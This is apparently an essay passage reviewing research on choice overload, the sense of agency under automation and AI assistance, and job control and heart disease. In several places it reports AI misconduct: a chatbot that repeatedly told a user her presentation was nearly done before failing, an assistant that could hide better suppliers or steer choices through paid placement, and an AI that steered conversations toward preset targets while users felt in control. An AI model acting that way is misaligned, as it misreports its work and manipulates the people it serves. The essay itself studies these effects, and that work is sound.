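Interest in choice overload grew after Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published *When Choice Is Demotivating* in 2000. In an upscale grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. Of the shoppers who passed, 60% stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the larger one. That is about 12 buyers per 100 passing shoppers for the smaller display and 2 for the larger.

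The coupon covered the brand's whole range whichever table a shopper had seen, so the displays changed how many jams shoppers looked at but not how many they could choose from when buying.

In the second experiment, students could write an optional essay for extra credit, choosing from either 6 topics or 30. Of the students offered 6 topics, 74% wrote an essay, compared with 60% of those offered 30. Students with the shorter list also wrote slightly better essays.

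In the third experiment, people chose a chocolate from 6 or 30, or tasted one the experimenters had picked. Afterwards, they could take their payment in chocolates or money.

| | No choice | Chose from 6 | Chose from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chocolate (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Took chocolates instead of money | 10% | 48% | 12% |

People who chose from 30 options enjoyed choosing more than those who chose from 6, but they also found it more difficult and frustrating. These reactions are only indirect signs of how much control they felt. Similarly, a shopper may leave a display without buying anything because she feels helpless, or because she can't be bothered to choose.

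### An average of zero

Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in a German supermarket and found practically no difference. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, then pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. The smaller sets averaged about 7 options and the larger ones 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means overload.

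The effects varied a good deal around that average. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the variance of the true effects was 0.12, which is a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.66 and 0.70, so a longer list could help considerably in one situation and do as much harm in another. Some of the experiments that varied a second factor found both:

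| What people chose | Longer list no worse | Longer list worse |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | −0.36, when people already had an ideal chocolate in mind | 0.72, when they did not |
| Pencils | −0.12, with one feature listed for each | 0.81, with six features |
| MP3 players | −0.28, with four features | 0.54, with nine features |
| Chocolates | 0.08, without time pressure | 1.21, under time pressure |

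Each of these figures comes from 80 people or fewer, and the last two come from only 21 people each. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that journal articles reported more overload than unpublished work, by about 0.27 standard deviations, so journals may have favoured the more surprising result.

Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected in 2010 that an average across such different conditions means little. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd answered in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* (2011) that they had first left out conditions in which people had clear preferences or little time. They added them because the journal's reviewers, one of whom later co-wrote the objection, asked them to. Without those conditions, the average was still only 0.04.

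Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- the options are hard to compare,
- the decision itself is difficult, for example because time is short,
- people are unsure what they want,
- people want to choose with as little effort as possible.

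After Chernev and colleagues accounted for these conditions, the overall effect of a longer list was significant.

The two results are compatible, because one is an average effect and the other concerns when an effect appears. Researchers still dispute how reliably the conditions produce overload. In 58 of the 63 comparisons from 2010, people had no strong preferences beforehand, and the average effect was still close to zero, so lacking strong preferences is not enough by itself to produce overload. Scheibehenne and his co-authors warned in their reply that choice overload becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can add a new condition after every failure to find it.

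### The best number of options

The average effect can also be zero if the best number of options differs from person to person. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, describe satisfaction as a curve that rises at first, because a longer list is more likely to contain something a person likes, and later falls, because comparing the options takes effort. Someone who knows the products can compare more of them before it becomes a burden, so her satisfaction peaks at a longer list. If an experimenter offers 6 options to one group and 24 to another, the longer list will help some people and harm others.

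Goal-attainment power also rises and then falls as a menu gets longer. Suppose an expert is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option, and a novice only 8 times as likely. The score is highest with 19 options for the expert and with 7 for the novice. Moving from 6 options to 24 has opposite effects on them:

| | 6 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.9 bits | 2.4 bits |
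| Novice | 1.2 bits | 0.7 bits |

The average of the two changes is close to zero, but the novice's channel capacity rises from 2.6 to 4.6 bits. If she feels less in control with 24 options, that feeling is a better guide than channel capacity to whether she will get what she wants.

Zhang and Xu looked for evidence of a moving peak in the experiments. If people's curves differed only in steepness, experiments with list sizes near the shared peak would all find small effects. If the peak moves, their results should vary most, because the longer list is too long for some people and not long enough for others. Zhang and Xu report that published results do vary most at intermediate sizes. They infer that overload exists and that the best number of options shifts with circumstances, though the existing data can't show how much each circumstance shifts it. Their inference also depends on which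 experiments were published, and those lean towards overload.

A field experiment on a shopping site avoids this selection problem by testing many list lengths at once. Long and colleagues varied how many recommended products 1.6 million customers saw, and found that the chance of buying rose and then fell as the list grew. A good part of the fall came from customers who did not click on anything. According to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers advise retailers to test how many products to recommend, even though showing more costs almost nothing. The experiment measured purchases, and a shop's most profitable list may not give customers the most control.

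### From no choice to some

In the chocolate experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied than people who chose from 6, but more satisfied than people who had no choice. Most of the evidence that choice motivates people comes from comparing some choice with none.

Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled 41 studies in 2008 and found that giving people a choice raised their intrinsic motivation by about 0.30 standard deviations, and also raised their effort, performance and belief in their own competence. The effect on motivation was larger when people made two to four choices in a row, and when the choices were irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a pen. Such a choice adds almost nothing to what a person can bring about, so if it motivates her more than an important one, motivation is a poor measure of how much objective control she has gained.

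Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado (2011) tested whether people value choosing for its own sake. While people lay in a brain scanner, a symbol showed them whether they would choose between two keys or have to press the one a computer selected. They could win the same amount of money either way. People liked the symbol for choice more, and it produced more activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards. They may have suspected that choosing improved their chances, although Klusowski and colleagues found in their experiments that choice alone rarely creates that illusion.

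People may also choose longer lists than they need because they value choosing. Bown, Read and Summers reported in 2003 that people tend to prefer an option that leads to a further choice, even when that choice won't get them anything better. In 2024, Peer Community In Registered Reports, which reviews studies before data collection, accepted Chan and Feldman's plan to repeat that work.

Neither Patall's group nor Leotti and Delgado studied long lists, so their results don't conflict with choice overload. Not everyone wants to choose for themselves, as shown by the children who worked harder when their mothers chose for them. The closest evidence on felt control comes from the 24-card experiment, in which people with 6 choices that mattered did not feel significantly less in control than people with 18. That experiment varied the number of decisions, not the number of options in each, but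 it suggests that most of the feeling of control comes with the first few decisions.

### When an assistant shortens the list

An assistant can search through more options than its user wants to read, so it usually has to leave some out. Suppose the bookkeeper needs a new supplier and her assistant finds 64. She would prefer one of them if she studied them all. On any list that includes that supplier, she is 20 times as likely to pick it as any particular other one. The assistant could show her all 64, or it could show her 8 chosen to suit her, which would include her preferred supplier nine times in ten. Or it could always show the same 8, whatever she needs.

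| | Average chance that she gets the supplier she wants | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 24% | 1.9 bits |
| 8 selected to suit her | 67% | 4.8 bits |
| The same 8 every time | 9% | 2.1 bits |

The tailored list nearly triples her chance of success. It would still be better than the full list if it included the right supplier only 40% of the time, because she picks much more reliably from 8 than from 64. Her channel capacity stays at 6 bits if she can ask to see the other 56 suppliers, but falls to 3 bits if she can't.

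The bottom row shows a weakness in goal-attainment power. The fixed list gets her the wrong supplier far more often than the full list, yet it scores higher, because an exponent of 2 gives more weight to a good chance at a few goals than to a small chance at many. An assistant that maximised this score could therefore hide 56 suppliers that she might need. With an exponent of 1, the full list would score higher, at 3.9 bits against 2.6.

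The bookkeeper may not be able to tell the good short list from the bad one. Both contain 8 suppliers, are easy to read, and leave the final choice to her. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over something an AI has produced does not by itself give a person control, and cites research showing that the options a system presents can steer what people do. If a supplier paid for its place on the list, she could choose freely among the 8 and never learn that the assistant had left out a better supplier.

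A list tailored to a person's known tastes can also leave out things she would have come to like. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own choices with those that AI agents made for them. Agents without personal information made less distinctive and less diverse choices than people did. In one of the studies, personalised agents made choices that were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than those of the people they chose for, but less diverse. The bookkeeper might get what she wants today from such an agent but be less prepared if she later wants something else.

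An assistant can instead show the user what it did not do. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested a display of the different routes an AI agent could have taken through a loosely specified task. Most participants preferred the display, and it reduced overreliance on the agent, but it also made the task more mentally demanding. The paper recommends the display mainly for high-stakes tasks that involve many criteria and depend on the user's circumstances. Choosing a supplier for several years might qualify.

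Asking the user questions before acting can make her feel less in control, even though it seems like it should do the opposite. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), 12 people replied to emails without AI, by writing their own prompts for an AI, or by answering AI-generated questions. They reported a weaker sense of agency and less control when they answered questions than with either other method. The difference was consistent across participants, but its size is uncertain with so few people. It may be because the AI chose the topics of the questions, so people were responding to those topics instead of setting their own.

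Developers can't settle these matters with simulated users. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) builds artificial shoppers that hesitate over products, and takes the settings for their hesitation from a meta-analysis in consumer psychology. Such shoppers can help developers compare designs, but if they hesitate over long lists, it's because their designers assumed people do.

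An experiment with real people would need to measure felt control and success separately. Researchers could ask each person to choose from a catalogue of 64 items, showing them either one item, all 64, a well-matched list of 8 or a random list of 8. Each person would then rate how much control they had over what they got, study the whole catalogue at leisure and name the item they would most have liked. The experiment would need both experts and novices, since the best list length probably differs between them.

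If felt control depends on the number of options, people who saw all 64 should give the highest ratings. If it depends on getting what one wants, people who saw the well-matched list should give higher ratings than those who saw the random one. If people rated the two short lists equally and above the full catalogue, the feeling of control would be coming from ease of choosing, and a developer could not use it to check whether an assistant had left out the right options. Another group could see the well-matched list with a button that opened the full catalogue. If the button raised ratings even among people who never pressed it, as the unused switch seemed to help people in Glass and Singer's noise experiments, an assistant that offered such a button could shorten the list without making users feel it had taken the choice away.

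## What automation and AI assistance do to the sense of agency

Even if the bookkeeper chooses the supplier herself, her assistant may compare the prices, place the order and confirm the delivery. Like the taxi passenger, she may then be sure of the result without feeling that she brought it about. Psychologists usually study that feeling, the sense of agency, one action at a time.

### Two ways to measure it

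Researchers distinguish the *feeling* of agency, which accompanies an action without reflection, from the *judgement* of agency, a conclusion people reach afterwards about what caused the result. They measure the judgement by asking people about it. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on writing with AI, people rated the statement "I felt in control during the writing process" from 1 to 7. But people answering such a question may be inferring what they caused rather than reporting what they felt.

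Researchers measure the sense of agency indirectly by asking people when events happened. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that when a person's voluntary action causes an event, the two seem closer together in time than they really are. They called this *intentional binding*. In the standard procedure, described in *Beyond the “urge to move”*, a person watches a fast-moving clock hand and presses a key when she likes. A tone follows, and she reports where the hand was when she pressed or when she heard the tone. On other trials, she presses without a tone or hears a tone without pressing, which shows how accurately she times each event by itself.

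Suppose that the tone comes 250 milliseconds (ms) after the press, and that one person makes these average errors:

| | By itself | Press followed by tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the press | 5 ms too early | 10 ms too late | 15 ms later |
| Time of the tone | 10 ms too late | 35 ms too early | 45 ms earlier |

The press and the tone have moved towards each other by 15 + 45 = 60 ms, so her binding score is 60 ms.

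Haggard's group also used magnetic pulses to the brain to make people's fingers move. The movement and the tone then seemed further apart in time, according to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*. That contrast persuaded many researchers that binding measures the sense of agency.

A quicker method is to ask people how long the gap between the press and the tone lasted. Their answers don't show whether the perceived time of the press or of the tone has shifted, but participants don't have to watch a clock, so researchers can use the method during complicated tasks.

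### Supervising an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both kinds of measure in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched a plane follow its route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The computer always detected the conflict, and took over the other steps one at a time:

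| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Set the heading | Engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the heading was engaged. People estimated that delay on nine trials at each level. They then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

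With each step that the computer took over, people judged the delay to be longer and their own part in the manoeuvre to be smaller. The difference in judged delay was clear at the two longer delays but not at 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues also found an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's delay estimates and ratings. They took this as support for binding as a measure of agency, but each correlation used only four pairs of numbers. Any two measures that change steadily as automation increases will be strongly correlated, whether or not they measure the same thing.

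In the first three levels, no manoeuvre happened until the person pressed the button, so people could still prevent it. Yet they felt less responsible for it as the computer took over choosing and setting the heading. An assistant that does the work and then asks for approval puts its user in much the same position.

In a 2012 experiment, David Coyle and colleagues varied how much a computer assisted people. A little assistance left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot reduced it, even while helping them reach their goals.

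Engineers worry for practical reasons that automation weakens people's sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as evidence that people may be unable to take over when automation fails. Some researchers think that losing the sense of agency is one reason people can't take over.

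### Does binding measure agency?

Several research groups now doubt that binding has much to do with intention. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a NeuroBanter blog post by a member of one of these groups, describes another explanation, that the brain perceives any events that seem to share a cause as closer together in time. A press and its tone would then seem closer together no matter who pressed.

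Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues tested this in virtual reality. People pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* reports equally strong binding whether people pressed the button or only watched the hand press it. But people reported more agency when they pressed it themselves, so the strength of binding did not match their reported agency.

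In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) tried to repeat the result and got a different one. They suspected that mixing short and long gaps at random had pulled everyone's estimates towards the middle and hidden a real difference, so they grouped gaps of the same length together. Across 26 people, the average estimate was 271 ms when people pressed, 308 ms when the button moved by itself and 335 ms when they watched the hand. The true average was 467 ms, so people underestimated the gap in all three cases, but most when they pressed. Two more experiments, including one that closely copied the original method, also failed to reproduce the result.

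Other evidence is mixed. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, found binding after both voluntary and involuntary movements, and concluded that it comes from combining sensations and predicting their timing. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, people of all ages from six up judged a gap shorter when an experimenter had caused the event than when nobody had, and shorter still when they had caused it themselves. The most plausible reading is that perceived causation produces much of the effect and acting intentionally adds to it.

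Intentional binding is a poor guide to any one person's sense of agency. According to *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, 15 of 35 people in one sample and 11 of 20 in another had an action or outcome score in the opposite direction from the one binding predicts. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, binding weakened as people learned a task, although people who perform better generally report more agency. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had people move a cursor to a button alone, jointly with a computer or jointly with another person. Binding was about equally strong in all three cases.

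The doubts matter most for the fully automatic level of the flight experiment. Nobody pressed a key there, so people estimated the gap between a green light and a message, both produced by the computer. They may have judged the gap longer only because a light seems a less likely cause than a key they have pressed. At the other three levels, people made the same keypress with the same consequence, so the rise in estimates across those levels must have another explanation. It may have been a weaker sense of agency, but people also had less to do as automation increased, which can make time seem to pass more slowly.

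The ratings avoid this problem because they don't depend on binding. They come from only 13 people, with one rating each per level, but the fall was large and consistent, so automation probably makes people judge that they caused less. It is uncertain whether it also weakens a feeling of agency that comes before any judgement.

### Telling a computer what to do

In the flight simulator, the computer prepared an action for a person to approve. With AI assistants, people more often give an instruction and leave the action to the computer. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this kind of instruction. In the first, 35 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. People underestimated the gap between the press and the beep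 but overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. It made no difference whether they had picked the direction with an arrow key or pressed the spacebar and let the computer pick at random.

The second experiment gave the instruction a purpose. Forty-seven people guided a ghost that gained or lost 10 points depending on whether it moved left or right, and the voice now responded directly to the key. This table gives the average errors, corrected for the length of the gap:

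| Gap | Average error |
|---|---|
| From the keypress to the computer's voice | 42 ms too short |
| From the voice to the ghost's movement | 31 ms too long (not significantly different from zero) |

Choosing the direction again made no difference to these estimates, but it greatly changed how people rated their own role. On a scale from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"), they mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ones when the computer had. Didion and colleagues conclude that people instinctively feel agency over a computer's immediate response to an instruction but not over the final result, though they may judge afterwards that they caused it. The researchers suggest that designers slow users down at important moments, so that users consider their responsibility before giving an instruction.

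The timing results are too weak to support this conclusion. The later gap ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, so people were judging the time between two things the computer did. Testing whether they felt they had moved the ghost would require estimates of the whole gap from the keypress to the movement. The correction for length also tends to make the errors average zero across the experiment, so a negative average for one gap pushes the other gap's average up. The difference of about 73 ms between the two averages is therefore more informative than whether either differs from zero, although the uncorrected errors apparently showed a similar pattern.

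The ratings are easier to interpret. The ghost moved only when somebody pressed a key, even when the computer chose the direction. People who could decide whether it moved but not where gave themselves little credit for the movement. A vague request to an AI assistant is rather like pressing a key and letting the computer choose the direction. If the comparison holds, a user who asks for "something for the Lisbon trip" will feel that she did less to cause the result than a user who names the hotel and the dates, even if both get the same booking.

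### Free choices that somebody else has steered

A person can also feel that she made a specific choice when somebody else steered it. Magicians call the technique *forcing*. Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, collects no new data but uses earlier experiments by Alice Pailhès, Gustav Kuhn and others to compare three kinds of force:

| Technique | What the spectator does | What the magician controls |
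|---|---|---|
| Position force | Takes any card from a row | Puts one card where people are most likely to take it |
| Criss-cross force | Cuts the deck wherever she likes | Shows her the same card wherever she cut |
| Equivoque | Points to one of several items | Decides afterwards whether pointing meant "keep this" or "remove this" |

In experiments with the criss-cross force, many spectators did not notice the trick and felt they had controlled which card appeared. People also reported a sense of choice, freedom and agency after equivoque.

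The spectators have very different amounts of objective control, though. With the position force, a spectator can get any card in the row by taking it. With the criss-cross force, the chance of seeing the magician's card is the same wherever she cuts, so the contingency is zero. An assistant can put its user in either situation. If it places one supplier at the top of a list, the bookkeeper can still pick another. If it asks whether she prefers supplier A or supplier B and finds a reason to order from A either way, her answer has no effect on the order.

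Toida argues that research on agency has concentrated on the link between an action and its result and neglected the link between a person and her choice. Binding scores would not detect an AI steering her choice, because they concern only what happens after she acts. Asking her whether she felt in control might not detect it either. Toida describes a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which an AI used questions and reframing to steer a conversation towards a target set in advance. People still reported relatively high agency. Toida concludes that such reports don't make an influence legitimate and may instead be a sign that people can't see its source. If they do notice the influence, they may stop feeling that they chose.

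The experiments on automation and on forcing therefore show opposite errors. People supervising an autopilot may feel they caused little even though they could have stopped the manoeuvre, while people whose cards are forced feel they caused a result they could not have changed.

### What daily users say

People who use chatbots every day give a much more positive account. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025. The main participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then talked to the researchers for about two hours at home or at work. In each city, four of them also did an interview with a friend or relative, which let the researchers check their accounts against that person's. Twelve gave another interview later.

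The most common report was of a stronger sense of being able to shape one's own life. Beacock and colleagues sort the gains people described into five kinds:

| Kind of gain | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT identified the part he couldn't name |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar used philosophical conversations to organise his thoughts |
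| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela calmed down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy compared personality profiles to prepare for an interview |
| Structural | Deal with institutions | Koh learned what to ask clinicians about his son's autism |

Structural gains were the least common. Most people reported more than one kind of gain. Charmaine, in Singapore, thought AI had improved how she wrote and spoke at work, and credited it with her higher pay and her male colleagues' respect.

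Serious errors did not stop them. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed it had helped her leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues infer that people weigh errors against how capable AI makes them feel, rather than just withdrawing their trust when it fails. That may be right, but they recruited daily users, so the study would have missed anyone who had given up after a failure like Rhonda's.

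People with less stable lives tended to use AI for more things and to report larger gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with a close circle of friends, used AI to save time on administration and did not feel that it had changed his potential. Angela may have gained more because she had less help to begin with. She may also have reported larger gains because she had a greater need to feel that something was working. Interviews can't separate these explanations.

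Confidence mattered too. Lila, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, kept revising emails with a chatbot and then blamed herself for the wasted time. She believed that whatever it wrote would be better than her own work, as the bookkeeper also seems to believe. Isaac, who had always felt in charge of his life, used AI often and reported no gain.

Beacock and colleagues warn that these gains may not last, and that some may be illusory or consist of greater confidence without new skills or material benefits. AI might also help people now while making them less able to act later. The experiments on skill after AI use give some support to that worry, and several participants shared it. One of them, Travis, noticed he was about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself that he was "getting dumb". People who felt more capable in their own lives generally felt no more able to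 influence the labour market, the government or AI itself.

The study shows how 51 committed users explained their own lives. Google, which makes one of the chatbots they used, funded it. *What 81,000 people*, a much larger set of interviews by Anthropic, another AI company, also found hope and alarm in the same people. One lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided.

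### Control over results and control over the process

Surveys can show whether these reports are typical. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) report two studies in *AI and Agency*, using a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. They distinguish *outcome control*, the gains people want in what they can do, from *process control*, how far people feel in control of the AI while using it. Rachel Xu and Beth Goldberg worked on both this paper and the interviews with daily users, so the two sources are not fully independent.

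Users mostly reported that AI helped them complete tasks, find information and learn, and these were also the benefits they valued most. Social and emotional benefits were less common and mattered less to them. Angela's experience therefore seems unusual among American users, which fits the finding that people in unstable circumstances gained the most.

In the other study, people who felt more able to shape what the AI produced also felt more in control while using it and reported larger gains in capability. Iyer and colleagues argue that developers should make both kinds of control a main aim. The correlation doesn't show that giving people more process control would increase their gains, since skilled users may steer an AI better and also get more out of it.

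Process control also depends on how a person already works. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of creative writing with AI, some writers normally edited as they drafted, and they did not feel the AI threatened their control, because they could still delete and rewrite as they always had. A writer who plans a whole piece before starting might feel differently about the same system.

### One action and a whole life

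The experiments and the interviews mostly concern different things. In an experiment, a person compares doing a task herself with letting a computer do part of it, and considers only a few seconds of activity. In an interview, she compares her life before AI with her life now, which includes things she would never have attempted without it. Liam did not work out the name of the door part himself and may have felt little agency over that answer, but he fixed the door.

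Suppose that the bookkeeper, in her first month with the assistant and before she started giving up, had rated how strongly she caused each result on the scale from the flight simulator:

| | Results | Rating for each | Average rating | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| With the assistant | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Nobody knows whether people add up their experiences like this. But she could truthfully tell an experimenter that she feels less responsible for her work and an interviewer that she has more power over it. Beacock and colleagues likewise say that the perception they studied can't be reduced to a direct feeling of control over actions and their consequences.

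The difference in scale probably explains much of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. Experimenters assign people to conditions, whereas the interviewers spoke to people who had chosen to use AI every day and had kept doing so. People looking back may also forget how much they could do before, or credit AI with changes that would have happened anyway.

No study described here asks the same people both how much they caused particular results and how able they feel to shape their lives. A study that did could recruit people who already use an assistant and randomly assign them to one of two versions for six months. One version would complete each task and report back, and the other would leave the main decisions to the user. Several times a week, just after a task, the researchers would ask participants how much they had caused the result. Once a month, they would ask how able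 participants felt to shape their lives. They would also record what participants achieved and test, at the beginning and end of the study, what they could do without the assistant. As in the noise experiment, about 175 people in each group would be enough to detect a fairly small difference.

If people feel more capable because they get more done, both groups should give similar monthly ratings as long as they achieve similar amounts, even if people whose assistant decides everything feel less responsible for each task. If the feeling depends on process control, people who make the main decisions should give higher ratings. If small losses of agency add up, ratings from people whose assistant decides everything might start high and fall over the six months. The test without the assistant would show whether people who felt more capable had actually become so.

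## Control at work, health and management by algorithm

Researchers have measured how much control large numbers of workers have at work, then followed them for years to see who falls ill. They either ask the workers themselves or use ratings from another source, such as a manager or a database of occupations. If control affects health mainly through what people believe about it, the workers' own answers should predict illness better than the other ratings.

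### The demand-control model

Most of this research uses a model that Robert Karasek published in 1979, which describes a job by its demands and its *decision latitude*. Demands are mainly workload and time pressure. Decision latitude combines *skill discretion*, the breadth of skills a worker can use and develop, with *decision authority*, her say over how the work is done. *Combined exposure to heavy physical workload and low job control*, a Swedish study, measures decision authority with questions about workers' control over the timing of tasks, the pace, the breaks and the structure of the work.

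High or low demands and high or low latitude give four types of job:

| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **High latitude** | Low-strain, such as a repairer with a steady trade | Active, such as a surgeon |
| **Low latitude** | Passive, such as a night watchman | High-strain, such as an assembly-line worker |

Karasek predicted that high demands do most harm when latitude is low, because a worker under pressure then has no way to deal with it. He also expected active jobs to develop people's abilities and passive jobs to let them fade, as deskilling through AI might.

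The first prediction is about an interaction, meaning that the combination does more harm than its two parts would lead one to expect. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, pooled the best available studies of heart disease. High demands alone went with a risk 1.03 times as high, and low control alone with a risk 1.10 times as high. If the two simply multiply, a worker with both has

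1.03 × 1.10 ≈ 1.13

times the risk. The pooled estimate for job strain, the combination of high demands and low control, was 1.14, which leaves almost nothing for an interaction to explain.

This is only a rough check, since the three figures come from different studies that divided workers differently. But three studies tested directly for an interaction between demands and control, and none found a significant one. In four studies, the estimate for strain rose from 1.14 to 1.37 after adjustment for demands and control separately, which would favour Karasek, but the margins of error were wide. A 2010 review of 83 studies on well-being by Jan Häusser and colleagues similarly found good support for separate effects of demands and control but little for the interaction.

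### British civil servants

The Whitehall II study has followed 10,308 civil servants in London since the late 1980s. *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) compared the civil servants' own reports of their control with personnel managers' independent assessments of their jobs. Low control by either measure predicted new heart disease over about five years, but job demands did not. The odds of a coronary event were 1.93 times as high for people who reported low control on two occasions, three years apart, as for people who reported high control both times.

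A 1998 analysis of the same civil servants found that low control was associated with heart disease, with an odds ratio of 2.38 when the workers reported their own control and 1.56 when outsiders assessed it. The analysis adjusted for employment grade, a tendency to see things negatively and the usual risk factors for heart disease.

The study also suggested why junior staff had more heart disease than senior staff. In *Contribution of job control and other risk factors to social variations* (1997), the odds of new heart disease were 1.50 times as high for men in the lowest grade as for men in the highest. Adjusting for control at work, height and standard risk factors such as smoking reduced this ratio to 0.95. Among women, it fell from 1.47 to 1.07. Low control contributed more to the gap than any other factor examined.

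### Larger studies and smaller effects

Later estimates are much lower. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) combined individual records from 13 European studies, including Whitehall II. Of the 197,473 workers, 15% reported job strain and 2,358 had a first heart attack or died of coronary disease over an average of 7.5 years. Workers with job strain had these events at 1.23 times the rate of other workers, after adjustment for age and sex (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37).

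Part of the drop from earlier estimates reflects publication bias. The three studies whose results had already appeared gave 1.43, and the ten that had not gave 1.16. If job strain does cause the extra disease, the share of all cases it accounts for is

0.153 × 0.23 ÷ (1 + 0.153 × 0.23) ≈ 3.4%,

where 0.153 is the proportion of workers with job strain and 0.23 is their excess risk. Kivimäki and colleagues cite a figure of 36% for smoking.

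Bonde and colleagues' estimate of 1.14, from 21 studies, is lower still. The estimate was 1.18 in studies that relied on workers' own reports and 1.06 in studies that used a *job-exposure matrix*, a table that gives everyone in an occupation the same score. The second figure has a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.13, so it is consistent with no effect. They conclude that the evidence does not establish that job strain causes heart disease, and that any true effect is probably small.

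### Reporting bias, social class and early illness

The gap between 1.18 and 1.06 suggests reporting bias. Someone who is unhappy, or who has an external locus of control, may describe any job as giving her little control. If she also notices more chest pain and sees a doctor sooner, her answers will predict heart disease even if her job has no effect on it. The Whitehall II studies from 1997 could have this bias because they counted chest pain that people reported themselves. Kivimäki and colleagues took most of their cases from hospital and death records, which reporting bias affects less.

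Errors in the outside assessments could also produce the gap, though. Suppose half of all workers have low control, which doubles their risk, and an assessor classifies three workers in four correctly. Of those rated low, 75% really have low control, so their average risk is 1.75 times that of a worker with high control. Those rated high include 25% with low control, and their average risk is 1.25 times as high. The assessor's ratings would therefore show a ratio of

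1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4,

although the true ratio is 2. No one in this example has exaggerated anything.

Job-exposure matrices do make such errors. *Comparing self-reported and O\*NET-based assessments of job control* (Fujishiro and Koessler, 2020) linked 7,041 American workers to O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The correlation between the workers' own reports of control and the database's scores was only 0.35. Low control in the database predicted poor health much less well for workers from racial and ethnic minorities than for white workers, whereas self-reported control predicted it about equally well for both. One likely reason is that people with the same job title are treated differently. The paper cites a study in which Black nursing assistants reported less control than white colleagues at the same workplace. If supervisors watched the Black assistants more closely,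 their reports reflected a real difference that the database missed.

*Validation of JEM Soignances Job-Exposure Matrix Through Comparison with Self-Reported Exposures* found that a matrix designed specifically for health workers in France had significant limitations for psychosocial conditions, though it did better on other working conditions.

Social class is a harder objection to answer, because people with little control at work also tend to have less money, less education and worse childhoods, all of which could damage their hearts. In Kivimäki and colleagues' data, adjusting for socioeconomic status lowered the estimate from 1.23 to 1.17. The association held at every level of status and was, if anything, stronger at the top (1.65) than at the bottom (1.24). But Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020) followed 1.6 million Danish employees in *Persistent and changing job strain and risk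 of coronary heart disease* and found an association that survived adjustment for income but disappeared when they also adjusted for education.

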